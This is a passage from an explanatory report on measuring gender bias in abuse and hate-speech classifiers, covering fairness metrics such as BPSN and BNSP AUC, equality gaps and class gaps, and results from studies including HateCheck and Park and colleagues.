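This doesn't invalidate the results on Dixon and colleagues' templates, where every term has the same share of toxic sentences, but it is a serious problem for collected comments. In a set of online comments that Jigsaw had people label, 14% of the comments about women were toxic, compared with 28% of those about gay people. Some researchers still use pinned AUC when each group has the same share of toxic texts. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, balanced the abusive and harmless texts within each group before applying the metric.

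Even with balanced data, pinned AUC cannot show whose scores are higher when there are only two groups and the second sample comes from the other group. In the example, the mixture for women and the mixture for men contain the same 80 sentences, so both have a pinned AUC of 0.87.

### Subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC

The replacements keep the four AUCs separate. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defines three measures for a group (the "subgroup") against all the other texts (the "background"). Here, "positive" means abusive and "negative" means harmless.

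| Measure | Abusive texts from | Harmless texts from | Value for women | A low value means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | subgroup | subgroup | 0.89 | the classifier confuses abusive and harmless texts about the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | background | subgroup | 0.75 | harmless texts about the group score too high |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | subgroup | background | 0.96 | abusive texts about the group score too low |

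A low BPSN AUC therefore indicates that the classifier may flag harmless sentences about women as abuse, and a low BNSP AUC indicates that it may miss abuse of women. In the example, the BPSN AUC is the low value, so the risk for women is false positives. If the women's and men's scores were swapped, the two AUC values would also swap, and the risk for women would be missed abuse.

The first version of Perspective shows why it helps to report the three AUCs separately. On the template sentences with "homosexual", Borkan and colleagues found an excellent subgroup AUC of 0.98 and BNSP AUC of 1.0. But the BPSN AUC was 0.43, which means that a harmless sentence containing the word scored higher, more often than not, than a toxic sentence about some other group.

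Each of the three measures draws all its abusive texts from one source and all its harmless texts from one source. Changing the proportion of abusive texts therefore doesn't change the expected result, which avoids the fault in pinned AUC.

With only two groups, the BPSN AUC for women equals the BNSP AUC for men, since both compare harmless sentences about women with abusive sentences about men. A value of 0.75 could mean that the harmless sentences about women score too high, or that the abusive sentences about men score too low. Comparing women with many groups instead of only men makes the first explanation easier to test, because one unusual group has less influence on the result.

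A good AUC also doesn't guarantee equal error rates at the threshold in use. Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon (2020), in *Learning Fair Scoring Functions*, give an invented example about loans. Among applicants who would repay, one group's scores are spread almost evenly between 0.6 and 1, while the other group's are mostly above 0.8 but sometimes low. Both groups have the same AUC when compared with the applicants who would not repay, which is equivalent to having equal BNSP AUCs. But a cautious bank with a high threshold would approve very different shares of the two groups. A website that deletes comments automatically also applies a threshold, so it needs the error rates at that threshold.

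Researchers have since used these three measures with language models. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) calculates them for each group and combines the results with a generalised mean. Unlike the sum in FPED, a mean does not grow just because there are more groups, but it still does not show which group has the problem.

All of these measures need a score for every text, but a prompted language model may return only a label. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* asked its four models for both a label and a confidence between 0 and 1. Such confidence values can be poor substitutes for a score. One of the models, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, gave a confidence of at least 0.9 for 84% of its wrong answers.

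### Average equality gaps

If a classifier gives slightly higher scores to every sentence about women but never ranks a harmless sentence above an abusive one, BPSN and BNSP AUC barely change. Borkan and colleagues added two measures, called average equality gaps. One compares the scores of harmless texts about a group with those of harmless background texts, and the other does the same for abusive texts.

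average equality gap = ½ − P(a background text scores higher than a text about the group)

If the two sets of scores are the same, the probability is one half and the gap is zero. The gap ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and a positive gap means that texts about the group tend to score higher. In the example, a harmless sentence about men outscores a harmless sentence about women with a probability of 0.305, again counting ties as half. The gap for harmless texts, called the negative average equality gap, is therefore 0.5 − 0.305 = 0.195. The gap for abusive texts, called the positive average equality gap, is 0.18. Both are above zero, so the classifier tends to give higher scores to texts about women, whether harmless or abusive. If both were below zero, the classifier would be more likely to miss abuse of women.

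The paper also defines the gap as an area between two curves and describes the definitions as equivalent, but the area version gives the opposite sign. The paper's tables follow the formula above.

In one of Borkan and colleagues' simulations, one group's scores were all a little too high, but a single threshold could still separate abusive from harmless texts for everybody. The three AUCs were 0.99 or 1.0, while both equality gaps were 0.42. The higher scores wouldn't affect a website with a well-placed threshold, but they could affect one that sorts comments by score.

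The gaps measure how often one group scores higher, not by how much. If every harmless sentence about women scored higher than every harmless sentence about men, the gap would be 0.5 whether the difference was 0.01 or 0.6. Scores can also differ between groups when the gap is zero. Borkan and colleagues simulated a group whose scores had the same average as everyone else's but were more spread out, and none of their five measures showed substantial bias.

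### Class gap

*Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* ran experiments with 15 measures, and only the two average equality gaps had a sign to show the direction of the bias. A simpler way to keep the direction is to subtract one error rate from the other and leave out the absolute value. Sobhani and Delany (2024), in *Towards Fairer NLP Models*, do this with what they call the class gap. For a class c, such as "abusive" or "harmless", it is:

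class gap(c) = TPR(c, female) − TPR(c, male)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of texts in a class that the classifier labels correctly. In the example, the classifier detects 90% of the abuse of women and 70% of the abuse of men, so the class gap for abusive texts is +0.20. It correctly labels 60% of the harmless sentences about women and 85% of those about men, so the class gap for harmless texts is −0.25. These gaps are the same size as FNED and FPED, respectively, but they also have signs.

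The signs of the gaps distinguish between classifiers with the same FPED and FNED. If the gap is positive for abusive texts and negative for harmless ones, the classifier flags sentences about women more readily. The second imaginary classifier, which made more errors of both kinds on sentences about women, would have two negative gaps, −0.20 and −0.25. A classifier that let more sentences about women through, both abusive and harmless, would have a negative gap for abusive texts and a positive one for harmless texts.

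The word "towards" can cause confusion because papers use it differently. Sobhani and Delany describe a positive class gap as a bias "towards females", meaning that the classifier performs better on texts about women. Park and colleagues use "towards female identity words" to describe a classifier that wrongly associates those words with abuse.

The class gap still depends on the threshold, and it only compares two groups. It also doesn't show whether the difference could be due to chance.

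### Within-template excess error

For more than two groups, *Same Sentence, Different Construct* uses a signed measure that compares each group with the average of the others on the same frames. Let e(t, g) be 1 if the classifier is wrong about frame t when it is filled with group g, and 0 if it is right. Then:

excess error(g) = the average over all frames t of [e(t, g) − the average of e(t, h) over the other groups h]

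The paper calculates this separately for hateful and harmless frames, giving an excess false negative rate and an excess false positive rate.

Suppose someone also fills the 20 abusive frames in the example with "Muslims", and the classifier misses 4 of them. The false negative rates are then 0.10 for women, 0.30 for men and 0.20 for Muslims. The excess for women is 0.10 minus the average of 0.30 and 0.20, which is −0.15. For men it is +0.15, and for Muslims it is zero. The excess errors always add up to zero across the groups, so this measure too is relative. If the classifier got worse at detecting abuse of men, the excess for women would fall even though the false negative rate for women had not changed.

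When every frame exists for every group, averaging the frame-by-frame differences gives the same result as subtracting one group's average error rate from the other's. Either calculation should leave out frames that exist only for some groups, such as HateCheck's reclaimed slurs.

A bootstrap can estimate the uncertainty in the excess error. For HateCheck's 325 shared hateful frames, a program draws 325 frames at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear several times and others not at all. It then recalculates the excess error. It does this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. The program draws whole frames, with all seven versions of each sentence, because a classifier that misses one version may well miss the others.

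A small test gives a wide interval. In the invented example, the classifier flags 8 of the 20 harmless frames for women and 3 for men, so the excess false positive rate for women is 0.25. If the three frames flagged for men are among the eight flagged for women, the two versions get different results in only 5 frames, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.45. It is fairly clear that the false positive rate is higher for women, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

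The interval also assumes that the frames are independent, which is doubtful. HateCheck includes respelled versions of some of its sentences, and the language model Hy4 tended to make the same errors on both versions, with a correlation of 0.55. The real uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat greater than the intervals indicate. The bootstrap also does not account for the possibility that another author would have written different frames.

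A standard bootstrap doesn't give reliable confidence intervals for FPED or other unsigned summaries. When Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups that a classifier treated exactly alike, the standard 95% bootstrap interval for the variance between groups never included the true value, zero. Sampling noise had already inflated the estimates, and resampling inflated them further. Lum and colleagues proposed a correction that subtracts both sources of noise, and in the same simulation its intervals included zero more than 99% of the time.

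### Which measure for which question?

*Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* advises researchers to begin with the question, then decide which kind of error matters, and only then choose a formula. It also recommends at least one measure based on decisions and one based on scores. For the example, with a threshold of 0.6 where one is needed, the choices look like this:

| Question | Measure | Result for women and men |
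|---|---|---|
| Does the classifier wrongly flag more harmless sentences about women? | class gap, harmless texts | −0.25 (yes) |
| Does it miss more abuse of women? | class gap, abusive texts | +0.20 (no, it misses more abuse of men) |
| How much do error rates vary over a list of terms? | FPED and FNED, divided by the number of terms | 0.125 and 0.10 |
| Can it rank abusive above harmless texts about women? | subgroup AUC | 0.89 |
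| Do harmless texts about women outscore abuse of others? | BPSN AUC | 0.75 (often) |
| Does abuse of women score below harmless texts about others? | BNSP AUC | 0.96 (rarely) |
| Are the scores for women higher or lower in general? | average equality gaps | +0.195 and +0.18 (higher) |
| Does it miss the same hateful sentence more often when it is about women? | within-template excess false negative rate | −0.20 (no) |

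All of these results describe one classifier and the same 80 sentences, so a number means little without the name of its measure. Even values of the same measure are seldom comparable across studies, because the researchers may have used different terms, comparison groups, frames, labels and thresholds. Park and colleagues report an FPED of 0.263 for one of their classifiers, and *Same Sentence, Different Construct* reports an excess false negative rate for women of 8.3 percentage points for Hy4. The first figure is about harmless sentences and compares women with men, while the second is about hateful sentences and compares women with six other protected groups, so the figures don't show that the first classifier is three times as biased.

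Ranking classifiers is reasonable when one study has tested them all on the same sentences, with the same measure and the same rule for setting the threshold. Across studies, comparing the direction of the bias is usually safer than comparing its size, as long as the comparison group and type of error are the same.

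## What did tests find in classifiers trained to detect sexism and misogyny?

In the founding study, Park and colleagues (2018) found that classifiers trained on sexist tweets flagged many more harmless sentences about women than about men, while classifiers trained on a broader collection of abusive tweets treated the two almost alike. Later studies found the same contrast, and also found that misogyny classifiers react differently to different words for women.

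Most of the classifiers from 2018 and 2019 were small neural networks trained on a few thousand or a few tens of thousands of tweets. Developers now use fine-tuned or prompted language models instead, so the old error rates can't be used to estimate those of a current system. The studies still help show where the bias came from, because they repeated the same test while changing the training data or the design of the classifier.

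### One test, two sets of tweets

Park and colleagues trained classifiers on two datasets. One had about 18,000 tweets, 33% of them labelled sexist. The other had 60,000 tweets from the collection by Founta and colleagues, with 18.5% in the merged category of abusive and hateful. They tried three types of network on each dataset:

- A convolutional neural network (CNN) examines runs of three to five words and keeps only the strongest response to each pattern it has learned.
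- A gated recurrent unit (GRU) reads the tweet word by word and updates a running memory.
- A GRU with attention reads the tweet in both directions and learns how much weight to give each word.

All three first turn each word into a word embedding, a list of numbers representing how people use it. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "woman" and "lady", get similar numbers. Park and colleagues started with either random numbers or ready-made embeddings from fastText (trained on Wikipedia) and word2vec (trained on Google News).

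The results for each of the nine combinations are averages over ten training runs. In this table, every column except the last describes the classifiers trained on sexist tweets.

| Network | Embeddings | AUC, held-out tweets | AUC, templates | FPED | FNED | FPED after training on abusive tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | random | 0.881 | 0.572 | 0.249 | 0.261 | 0.045 |
| CNN | fastText | 0.906 | 0.620 | 0.327 | 0.323 | 0.001 |
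| CNN | word2vec | 0.906 | 0.635 | 0.263 | 0.305 | 0.021 |
| GRU | random | 0.854 | 0.536 | 0.136 | 0.132 | 0.010 |
| GRU | fastText | 0.887 | 0.661 | 0.284 | 0.312 | 0.018 |
| GRU | word2vec | 0.887 | 0.633 | 0.254 | 0.301 | 0.037 |
| GRU with attention | random | 0.868 | 0.586 | 0.219 | 0.236 | 0.039 |
| GRU with attention | fastText | 0.891 | 0.639 | 0.365 | 0.324 | 0.005 |
| GRU with attention | word2vec | 0.890 | 0.631 | 0.306 | 0.315 | 0.026 |

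The classifiers trained on sexist tweets had gaps in false positive rates (FPED) of 13.6 to 36.5 percentage points, always against female terms. The gap never exceeded 4.5 points for those trained on abusive tweets.

The classifiers trained on sexist tweets also performed poorly on the templates overall. Their AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on held-out tweets but only 0.54 to 0.66 on the templates, where guessing would give 0.5. After training on abusive tweets, the same networks scored between 0.85 and 0.999 on the templates.

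Park and colleagues don't report the error rates behind these differences, but they can be roughly estimated. For the CNN with word2vec, an AUC of 0.635 suggests that the overall false positive and false negative rates were both around 40%, if the equal error rate threshold was set on the templates. An FPED of 0.263 would then mean that the classifier flagged about 53% of the harmless sentences about women and 27% of those about men. An FNED of 0.305 would mean that it flagged about 75% of the abusive sentences about women and 45% of those about men. By this estimate, it was more likely to flag a harmless sentence about a woman than an abusive one about a man.

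The labels could explain part of this, because the templates count it as an error to ignore abuse of men, which a sexism classifier may be right to do. But they can't explain all of it. A classifier that flagged every abusive sentence about women and nothing else would have an FNED of 1, but its FPED would be 0 and its AUC on the templates would be 0.75. All nine classifiers trained on sexist tweets had a lower AUC and an FPED well above zero.

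### What was wrong with the training data?

Park and colleagues attribute the gap to the shortage of harmless tweets about women in the sexist dataset. They attribute the better results on the abusive tweet dataset to its size, class balance and systematic collection. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, because the two datasets differ in all these ways and in what their labels mean. Class balance is also an odd explanation, since the sexist dataset was closer to an even split.

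In 2023, Sobhani and colleagues made some of the missing comparisons by training one type of recurrent network on three collections of tweets and testing it with female, male and gender-neutral terms. The first collection came from the same source as Park and colleagues' sexist tweets but also included that source's racist tweets.

| Training tweets | Number | Share abusive | BPSN AUC: female, male, neutral | BNSP AUC: female, male, neutral |
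|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist and racist | about 17,000 | 31% | 0.58, 0.79, 0.81 | 0.87, 0.68, 0.68 |
| Abusive and hateful (Founta and colleagues) | nearly 100,000 | 32% | 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.98, 0.96 |
| Hateful and offensive (Davidson and colleagues) | 8,305 | 50% | 0.78, 0.90, 0.88 | 0.92, 0.83, 0.83 |

The classifier trained on the sexist and racist tweets had a BPSN AUC of 0.58 for women, which means that a harmless sentence about a woman scored higher than an abusive sentence about someone else roughly 42% of the time. The same problem appears in the low BNSP AUCs for male and neutral terms, which mean that abusive sentences with those terms often scored below harmless sentences with other terms.

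These results make two of the proposed explanations less likely. The smallest dataset produced a smaller gap than the one twice its size, so a shortage of data can't be the only cause. Class balance doesn't explain the gap either, because the first two datasets had almost the same share of abusive tweets but very different results.

The remaining possible explanations are how researchers found the tweets and what the labels mean. These are hard to separate because both tie words for women to the label "sexist". A cleaner experiment would keep the sexist tweets and add harmless tweets about women. Park and colleagues did something similar when they added copies of the sexist dataset with male and female words swapped, and FPED fell by more than half in all three networks. This is the best evidence in their study that the classifiers learned to associate words for women with sexism.

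### Are sentences about women or about men the exception?

Sobhani and colleagues also tested neutral terms such as "parent" and "sibling". In two of the three datasets, the results for these terms were close to those for male words, while the results for female words differed from both. The classifiers therefore probably gave unusually high scores to sentences about women, rather than unusually low scores to sentences about men.

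Sobhani and colleagues consider other reasons for the similarity, including that some of the neutral words are rare and that neutral job titles such as "actor" are often also the male form. They also measured where thirteen neutral words lie between "he" and "she" in the word2vec embeddings. Ten of them, including "child", "parent" and "spouse", were on the male side, while "they", "them" and "kid" were on the female side. This result is hard to interpret because they don't report the same measurement for words unrelated to gender. A simpler explanation for the similarity is that neither male nor neutral words had a strong association with abuse in the training tweets.

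Because the original training data contained little neutral language, Sobhani and colleagues used a program to rewrite 60% of the tweets that contained replaceable gendered words, changing "she is an actress" to "they are an actor", for example. They didn't check whether the labels still fitted. Some tweets may have stopped being sexist once they no longer mentioned women, but they kept the abusive label. If this had any effect, it probably strengthened the association between neutral words and abuse, making neutral terms behave more like female ones. The result is more convincing because neutral terms still behaved like male ones.

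One of their measures seems to contradict this account. On the two datasets with a clear gap, the average equality gaps for women were negative, which Sobhani and colleagues interpret as a downward shift in scores. But lower scores for women would raise their BPSN AUC and lower their BNSP AUC, and the table shows the opposite pattern. They most likely calculated the gaps with the opposite sign from the usual one.

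The near-perfect results for the tweets from Founta and colleagues show that the classifier ranked almost all the abusive template sentences above the harmless ones. But at the threshold it used, it still missed 53% of the abusive sentences. Sobhani and colleagues don't give the error rates by gender, so the classifier could have missed more abuse of one gender than of the other.

### Did the embeddings or the type of network matter?

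The experiment by Park and colleagues is a better test of embeddings because they changed the embeddings while keeping the network and the tweets the same. With sexist tweets, ready-made embeddings increased FPED in all six comparisons with random ones. They connect this to earlier research that found gender stereotypes in word embeddings.

Two of their own results count against that explanation. When they replaced word2vec with a version that other researchers had altered to remove gender stereotypes, FPED rose in all three networks. With abusive tweets, ready-made embeddings lowered FPED in four of the six comparisons.

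Another possibility is that ready-made embeddings help a classifier apply what it has learned about one word to similar words. If it has learned from sexist tweets that "women" is a sign of sexism, it will also react to "girl" and "lady". If it has learned from a more balanced dataset that "disgusting" is a sign of abuse, it will also recognise "filthy". This would explain why the same embeddings increased the gap with one dataset and often reduced it with the other, but Park and colleagues didn't test it.

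The CNN and the GRU with attention also had larger gaps than the plain GRU. Both can give a lot of weight to a single word, which helps them find insults but may also make them rely on the word "woman". The evidence for this is weaker. With word2vec, the CNN's FPED was 0.263 and the plain GRU's was 0.254, a difference that may be due to chance, since the variation across the ten runs is unknown. The GRU with attention also reads text in both directions, so attention isn't the only difference between it and the plain GRU. After training on abusive tweets, the plain GRU no longer had the smallest gap with every type of embedding.

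Nascimento, Cavalcanti and Da Costa-Abreu (2024), in *Gender bias detection on hate speech classification*, tested many more combinations. They converted tweets into numbers in six ways, including simple word counts, GloVe embeddings and the pre-trained language model BERT, and used the numbers to train six standard types of classifier. They did this for three datasets and tested the results on 10,728 template sentences, filled with twelve words for women and twelve for men. They divided FPED and FNED by the number of terms, so a value of 0.2 means that a term's error rate was on average 20 percentage points away from the overall rate. These are some of the 108 results:

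| Training tweets | Text as | Classifier | FPED per term | FNED per term | AUC on templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate against women and immigrants | word counts | decision tree | 0.228 | 0.223 | 0.518 |
| Hate against women and immigrants | BERT | decision tree | 0.035 | 0.037 | 0.533 |
| Sexist and racist | word counts | decision tree | 0.212 | 0.215 | 0.508 |
| Sexist and racist | BERT | decision tree | 0.043 | 0.051 | 0.510 |
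| Sexist and racist | GloVe | logistic regression | 0.251 | 0.250 | 0.498 |
| Sexist and racist | BERT | logistic regression | 0.112 | 0.131 | 0.510 |
| Sexist and racist | word counts | XGBoost | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 |

A decision tree classifies a tweet through a series of tests on single features, such as whether it contains "women", so its large gap when using word counts is consistent with the idea that reliance on single words increases bias. But logistic regression, which combines all the features, had an even larger gap when using GloVe. The text representation and the type of classifier both affected the gap, and the effect of each depended on the other.

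All of these results call for caution because the AUC on the templates (last column) ranged from 0.48 to 0.57 across the 108 combinations, so none of the classifiers could reliably tell hateful sentences from harmless ones. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, had no gap with word counts, presumably because it gave nearly every template sentence the same label, although its AUC on held-out tweets was 0.83. A small gap on this test may therefore only mean that a classifier hardly responded to the sentences.

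Nascimento and colleagues deleted very common words before classification, which may have contributed to these results. Standard lists of such words include "no" and "not", and without them a sentence that rejects hatred can look the same as one that expresses it. Many of the template sentences came from HateCheck, which deliberately includes such pairs.

Their averages also don't show whether women were at a disadvantage. The error rates for "girl" and "wife" could differ widely even if the averages for women and men were equal. This could easily happen with word counts, which covered at most 2,000 words, because a classifier would react to "women" if that word was among them and ignore "grandmother" if it wasn't.

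Nascimento and colleagues used BERT only to represent the text and didn't fine-tune it, so the small gaps they found may not carry over to fine-tuned classifiers. Tonelli and a co-author (2021) tested two BERT-based classifiers, one trained on general abuse and the other on misogyny, and report that both performed very poorly on tests for bias.

### Different words for women

Nozza and colleagues trained a misogyny classifier on 4,000 English tweets from a 2018 competition, 45% of them misogynous. The classifier used a pre-trained program, the Universal Sentence Encoder, to turn each tweet into numbers and a small neural network to classify it. It classified 72% of the test tweets correctly, compared with 70% for the competition's winner. Its AUC was 0.717 on the tweets and 0.634 on the templates, which they used to compare words for women only with each other.

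Nozza and colleagues report an FPED of 17.49 and an FNED of 20.64. Like Dixon and colleagues' totals, these are too large for a single run and probably cover all ten. If so, the terms' false positive rates differed from the overall rate by about 0.15 on average, and their false negative rates by about 0.17. Each term appeared in 61 harmless and 61 misogynous sentences. With that many, chance alone would produce an average difference of about 0.05 at most, so the classifier did treat the terms differently.

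Both average equality gaps were positive for "women", one of the most frequent terms in the tweets, so sentences with that word tended to score higher than sentences with other terms. The classifier also confused misogynous and harmless sentences that contained the same word.

A year after Nozza and colleagues published their test, a competition in detecting misogyny in Italian tweets adopted the same approach (Fersini, Nozza and Rosso, 2020, *AMI @ EVALITA2020*). One of its two tasks included a test for bias. Half of a system's score in that task was its AUC on real tweets, and the other half came from its subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUCs on 1,908 template sentences with words such as "moglie" (wife) and "fidanzata" (girlfriend). The teams also received 2,014 labelled template sentences for training, so they could prepare for this kind of sentence.

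Four teams submitted eleven entries. The best, from Jigsaw, scored 0.882, and the next best, from PoliTeam at the Polytechnic University of Turin, scored 0.818. A simple word-count baseline scored 0.602, and two entries scored slightly lower. Jigsaw was the only team that tried to reduce the bias. It added harmless Wikipedia sentences that contained the identity terms.

The rankings changed between tasks. In the other task, which tested the detection of misogyny and aggressiveness on real tweets only, fabsam's best entry scored 0.734 and PoliTeam's best scored 0.683. In the task with the bias test, PoliTeam scored 0.818 and fabsam scored 0.705. Jigsaw's two entries had similar scores on real tweets, 0.741 and 0.738, but scored 0.882 and 0.649 in the task with the bias test. If the teams entered the same systems in both tasks, performance on ordinary tweets poorly predicted performance on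 the templates.

Many of the errors on the templates involved unusual words. About 39% of the predictions for sentences with "nonna" (grandmother) were wrong, and systems often misclassified the harmless phrase "nonne belle" (beautiful grandmothers). About 48% of the predictions were wrong for sentences with two rare verbs meaning "beat up" and "torture". An error on "nonna" could simply come from a lack of examples in the training tweets, as with the rare words that Nozza and colleagues left out of their English test.

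On real tweets, Fersini and colleagues also found that most of the systems misclassified short hateful messages aimed at men as misogynous when only an account name identified the target, as in an insult to a male footballer. Their templates couldn't reveal this fault, because a system that treats all hostility as misogyny can do well when every target is a woman.

Godoy and Tommasel, in *Is My Model Biased?*, tested a misogyny classifier on one word at a time. They trained it on the same English tweets that Nozza and colleagues used, after shortening words to their stems. The classifier gave the stem "femal" a 92% probability of being misogynous and "ladi" 91%. Another version, trained on definitions from the website Urban Dictionary, gave "woman" a probability that rounds to 100%.

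Godoy and Tommasel then checked whether word counts in the training data could have predicted these results. For the tweets, they compared the five words that scored highest on their own with the five that ranked highest for uneven use in misogynous tweets. Only "bitch" was on both lists. For Urban Dictionary, the lists shared three words, but "woman" was not one of them. Lists of five words allow only a limited comparison, and the ranking of uneven words also favoured frequent ones. Still, they give a good reason not to infer a classifier's bias from word counts alone, because a word's effect also depends on the other words the classifier can use.

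### When a difference in scores changes nothing

The 2025 survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* includes an example from Perspective, which is not a sexism classifier. The unfinished sentence "The mother is a" got an insult score of 0.081, about 30% higher than the 0.062 for "The father is a". These were the highest insult scores in a set of 405 prompts with female terms and 405 with male terms, so none of the 810 prompts would count as an insult at any usual threshold, such as 0.5.

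The difference was larger for another set of prompts, which asked a language model to say something negative while speaking as a man or a woman. One of these prompts got a toxicity score of 0.324 in the female version and 0.285 in the male version, both below 0.5. The survey found no reliable difference in toxicity scores between women and men in a third set, which contained sentences about people's emotions.

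The survey attributes the higher scores for "mother" and similar words to the way the prompts frame women. That can't explain a difference in scores between two prompts that are identical except for "mother" and "father", because the framing is the same. The difference must come from how Perspective scores the two words.

A difference of 0.02 would only affect decisions about comments whose scores are close to the threshold. The "mother" and "father" prompts score far from the threshold, so they don't show whether the difference stays that small for such comments.

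## Do hate speech classifiers miss abuse aimed at women?

Some hate speech classifiers do miss abuse aimed at women. The sexism classifiers of 2018 and 2019 mostly had the opposite problem and flagged too many harmless sentences about women. But when Röttger and colleagues ran HateCheck on classifiers built to detect hate speech, one missed more than half of the hateful sentences about women, although it caught most of the same sentences when they were about other groups. Tests in 2024 found smaller gaps in the same direction in several newer classifiers.

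### The first HateCheck results

Röttger and colleagues tested four classifiers. They fine-tuned two BERT models, one on 24,783 tweets from Davidson and colleagues and the other on 99,996 tweets from Founta and colleagues. They trained both to separate "hateful" tweets from all others. The other two classifiers were commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. For Perspective, the researchers used the "identity attack" score with a threshold of 0.5, because it measures something closer to hate speech than the toxicity score does.

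The table gives the percentage of sentences each classifier labelled correctly. Every group has the same 421 sentences, with only the identity term changed.

| Group | BERT-Davidson | BERT-Founta | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.9 | 52.3 | 80.5 | 23.0 |
| Trans people | 69.1 | 69.4 | 80.8 | 26.4 |
| Gay people | 73.9 | 74.3 | 80.8 | 25.9 |
| Black people | 69.8 | 72.2 | 80.5 | 26.6 |
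| Disabled people | 71.0 | 37.1 | 79.8 | 23.0 |
| Muslims | 72.2 | 73.6 | 79.6 | 27.6 |
| Immigrants | 70.5 | 58.9 | 80.5 | 25.9 |

BERT-Davidson misclassified 65% of the sentences about women and between 26% and 31% of those about each of the other groups. BERT-Founta also did poorly on sentences about women, but it did worst on those about disabled people. Ordinary testing on held-out tweets did not reveal these weaknesses, and the two classifiers had almost identical overall scores, 70.8 and 70.3 out of 100.

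### What the percentages hide

Accuracy counts both missed abuse and false alarms as errors. Because 325 of the 421 frames are hateful, a program that flagged nothing would score 22.8%, and one that flagged everything would score 77.2%.

SiftNinja's similar scores for all seven groups are therefore equal failure. Over the whole of HateCheck, it caught only 9.0% of the hateful sentences.

Perspective's 80% is only about three percentage points better than flagging every sentence. Based on the accuracy Röttger and colleagues report for each type of sentence, Perspective missed an estimated 5% to 8% of the hateful sentences in the shared frames and wrongly flagged an estimated 60% to 68% of the harmless ones. It flagged 96% of harmless sentences such as "No [identity term] deserves to die".

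Perspective made between 81 and 86 errors for each group, but the mixture of missed abuse and false alarms could still differ.

Most of BERT-Davidson's errors on sentences about women were missed abuse. It made 274 errors on these sentences, and at most 96 can be false alarms because only 96 of the sentences are harmless. It must therefore have missed at least 178 of the 325 hateful ones, or 55%. For trans people, the group with the next lowest accuracy, it made 130 errors. Even if all of those were missed abuse, the rate would be 40%. The results by type of sentence narrow the range further, showing that BERT-Davidson missed on average between 8% and 17% of the hateful sentences about the other six groups.

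The same reasoning doesn't settle the question for BERT-Founta. It missed at least 105 hateful sentences about women, but it could have missed as many as 129 about trans people. It missed at least 169 of the 325 hateful sentences about disabled people.

### How annotators labelled sexist tweets

The labels in the training data are the most likely reason for BERT-Davidson's poor results on women. Davidson and colleagues searched Twitter for words from Hatebase, an online list of terms that internet users consider hateful. At least three people then labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither.

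The annotators' definition of hate speech covers language that expresses hatred towards a group or is meant to insult its members, and it does not exclude women. Annotators were also instructed to consider the context and not to treat a word as proof of hate speech, however offensive it was. Even so, Davidson and colleagues concluded that people tended to see racist and homophobic slurs as hateful and sexist language as merely offensive.

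They reached this conclusion by reading tweets, and they don't report how many sexist tweets received each label. Some of the "offensive" labels may be right, because many of the tweets quote rap lyrics or use "bitch" in everyday conversation without attacking women as a group. But a classifier learns from these labels whether or not they are right.

In the published data, 5.8% of the tweets are hateful, 77.4% are offensive and 16.8% are neither. Röttger and colleagues combined the offensive and neither categories into "non-hateful", in keeping with the original definitions. If annotators labelled most of the sexist tweets offensive, those tweets became training examples of non-hateful text.

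BERT-Davidson's treatment of slurs fits this explanation. Among HateCheck's harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, it flagged none of the 15 with "bitch" but all 47 with slurs for gay people. It had apparently learned to treat the homophobic words as hateful and the sexist word as not hateful, much as the annotators had. This evidence is indirect. A direct test would be to relabel the sexist tweets, retrain the classifier and see whether it missed less abuse of women.

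The results for BERT-Founta, which was trained on tweets from Founta and colleagues, are harder to explain. Their definition of hate speech explicitly mentions gender and disability, yet the classifier was least accurate for women and disabled people. Annotators may have applied the definition unevenly, or the 4,965 hateful tweets may have included too few attacks on these groups for the classifier to learn from.

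### Why the direction can reverse

The same tweets can produce a classifier that flags too many sentences about women or one that flags too few, depending on what happens to the "offensive" label. These invented figures show how:

| 100 tweets that mention | Hateful | Offensive | Neither | Abusive if "hateful" and "offensive" are merged | Abusive if only "hateful" counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
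| Women | 4 | 86 | 10 | 90% | 4% |
| Men | 2 | 38 | 60 | 40% | 2% |
| Muslims | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60% | 40% |

When the labels are merged, a word for women is the strongest sign of abuse in the table, so a classifier may flag "You are a good woman". If only "hateful" counts, the same word is a sign that a tweet is probably acceptable, at least compared with a tweet about Muslims, so the classifier may miss "I hate women" but catch "I hate Muslims".

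Two published results on the tweet dataset from Davidson and colleagues follow this pattern. Sobhani and colleagues merged "hateful" and "offensive", and their classifier scored harmless sentences about women too high. Röttger and colleagues counted only "hateful" tweets, and their classifier missed abuse of women.

The studies differed in more than their labels. Sobhani and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a smaller selection of the tweets, tested it on simpler sentences, and compared women with men, whereas HateCheck compares women with other protected groups. In the invented table, the choice of comparison group matters as much as the labels. When only "hateful" counts, the figures for women and men are almost the same, and the large difference is between women and Muslims. BERT-Davidson may have missed just as much hatred of men, but HateCheck has no sentences about men to test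 this.

To isolate the effect of merging, researchers would have to train one type of classifier twice on the same tweets, once with each set of labels, and test both versions on sentences about women, men and other groups. Until someone does this, the change of labels is a good but unproven explanation for the reversal.

### Newer classifiers

Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, also used HateCheck, but they compared scores instead of counting correct labels. This let them detect a difference even where it did not change the decision. They used 333 frames that exist for all seven groups. For each frame, they subtracted the median of the seven scores from each score, then averaged the results for each group. A negative average for women means the classifier tends to give sentences about women lower scores than the same sentences about other groups.

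They tested four systems:

- HateBERT is a version of BERT with further training on posts from banned Reddit communities. The variant they used was fine-tuned to detect offensive language.
- ToxDect-roberta learned from the tweets of Founta and colleagues, and its developers designed it to be less biased.
- Perspective again supplied its "identity attack" score.
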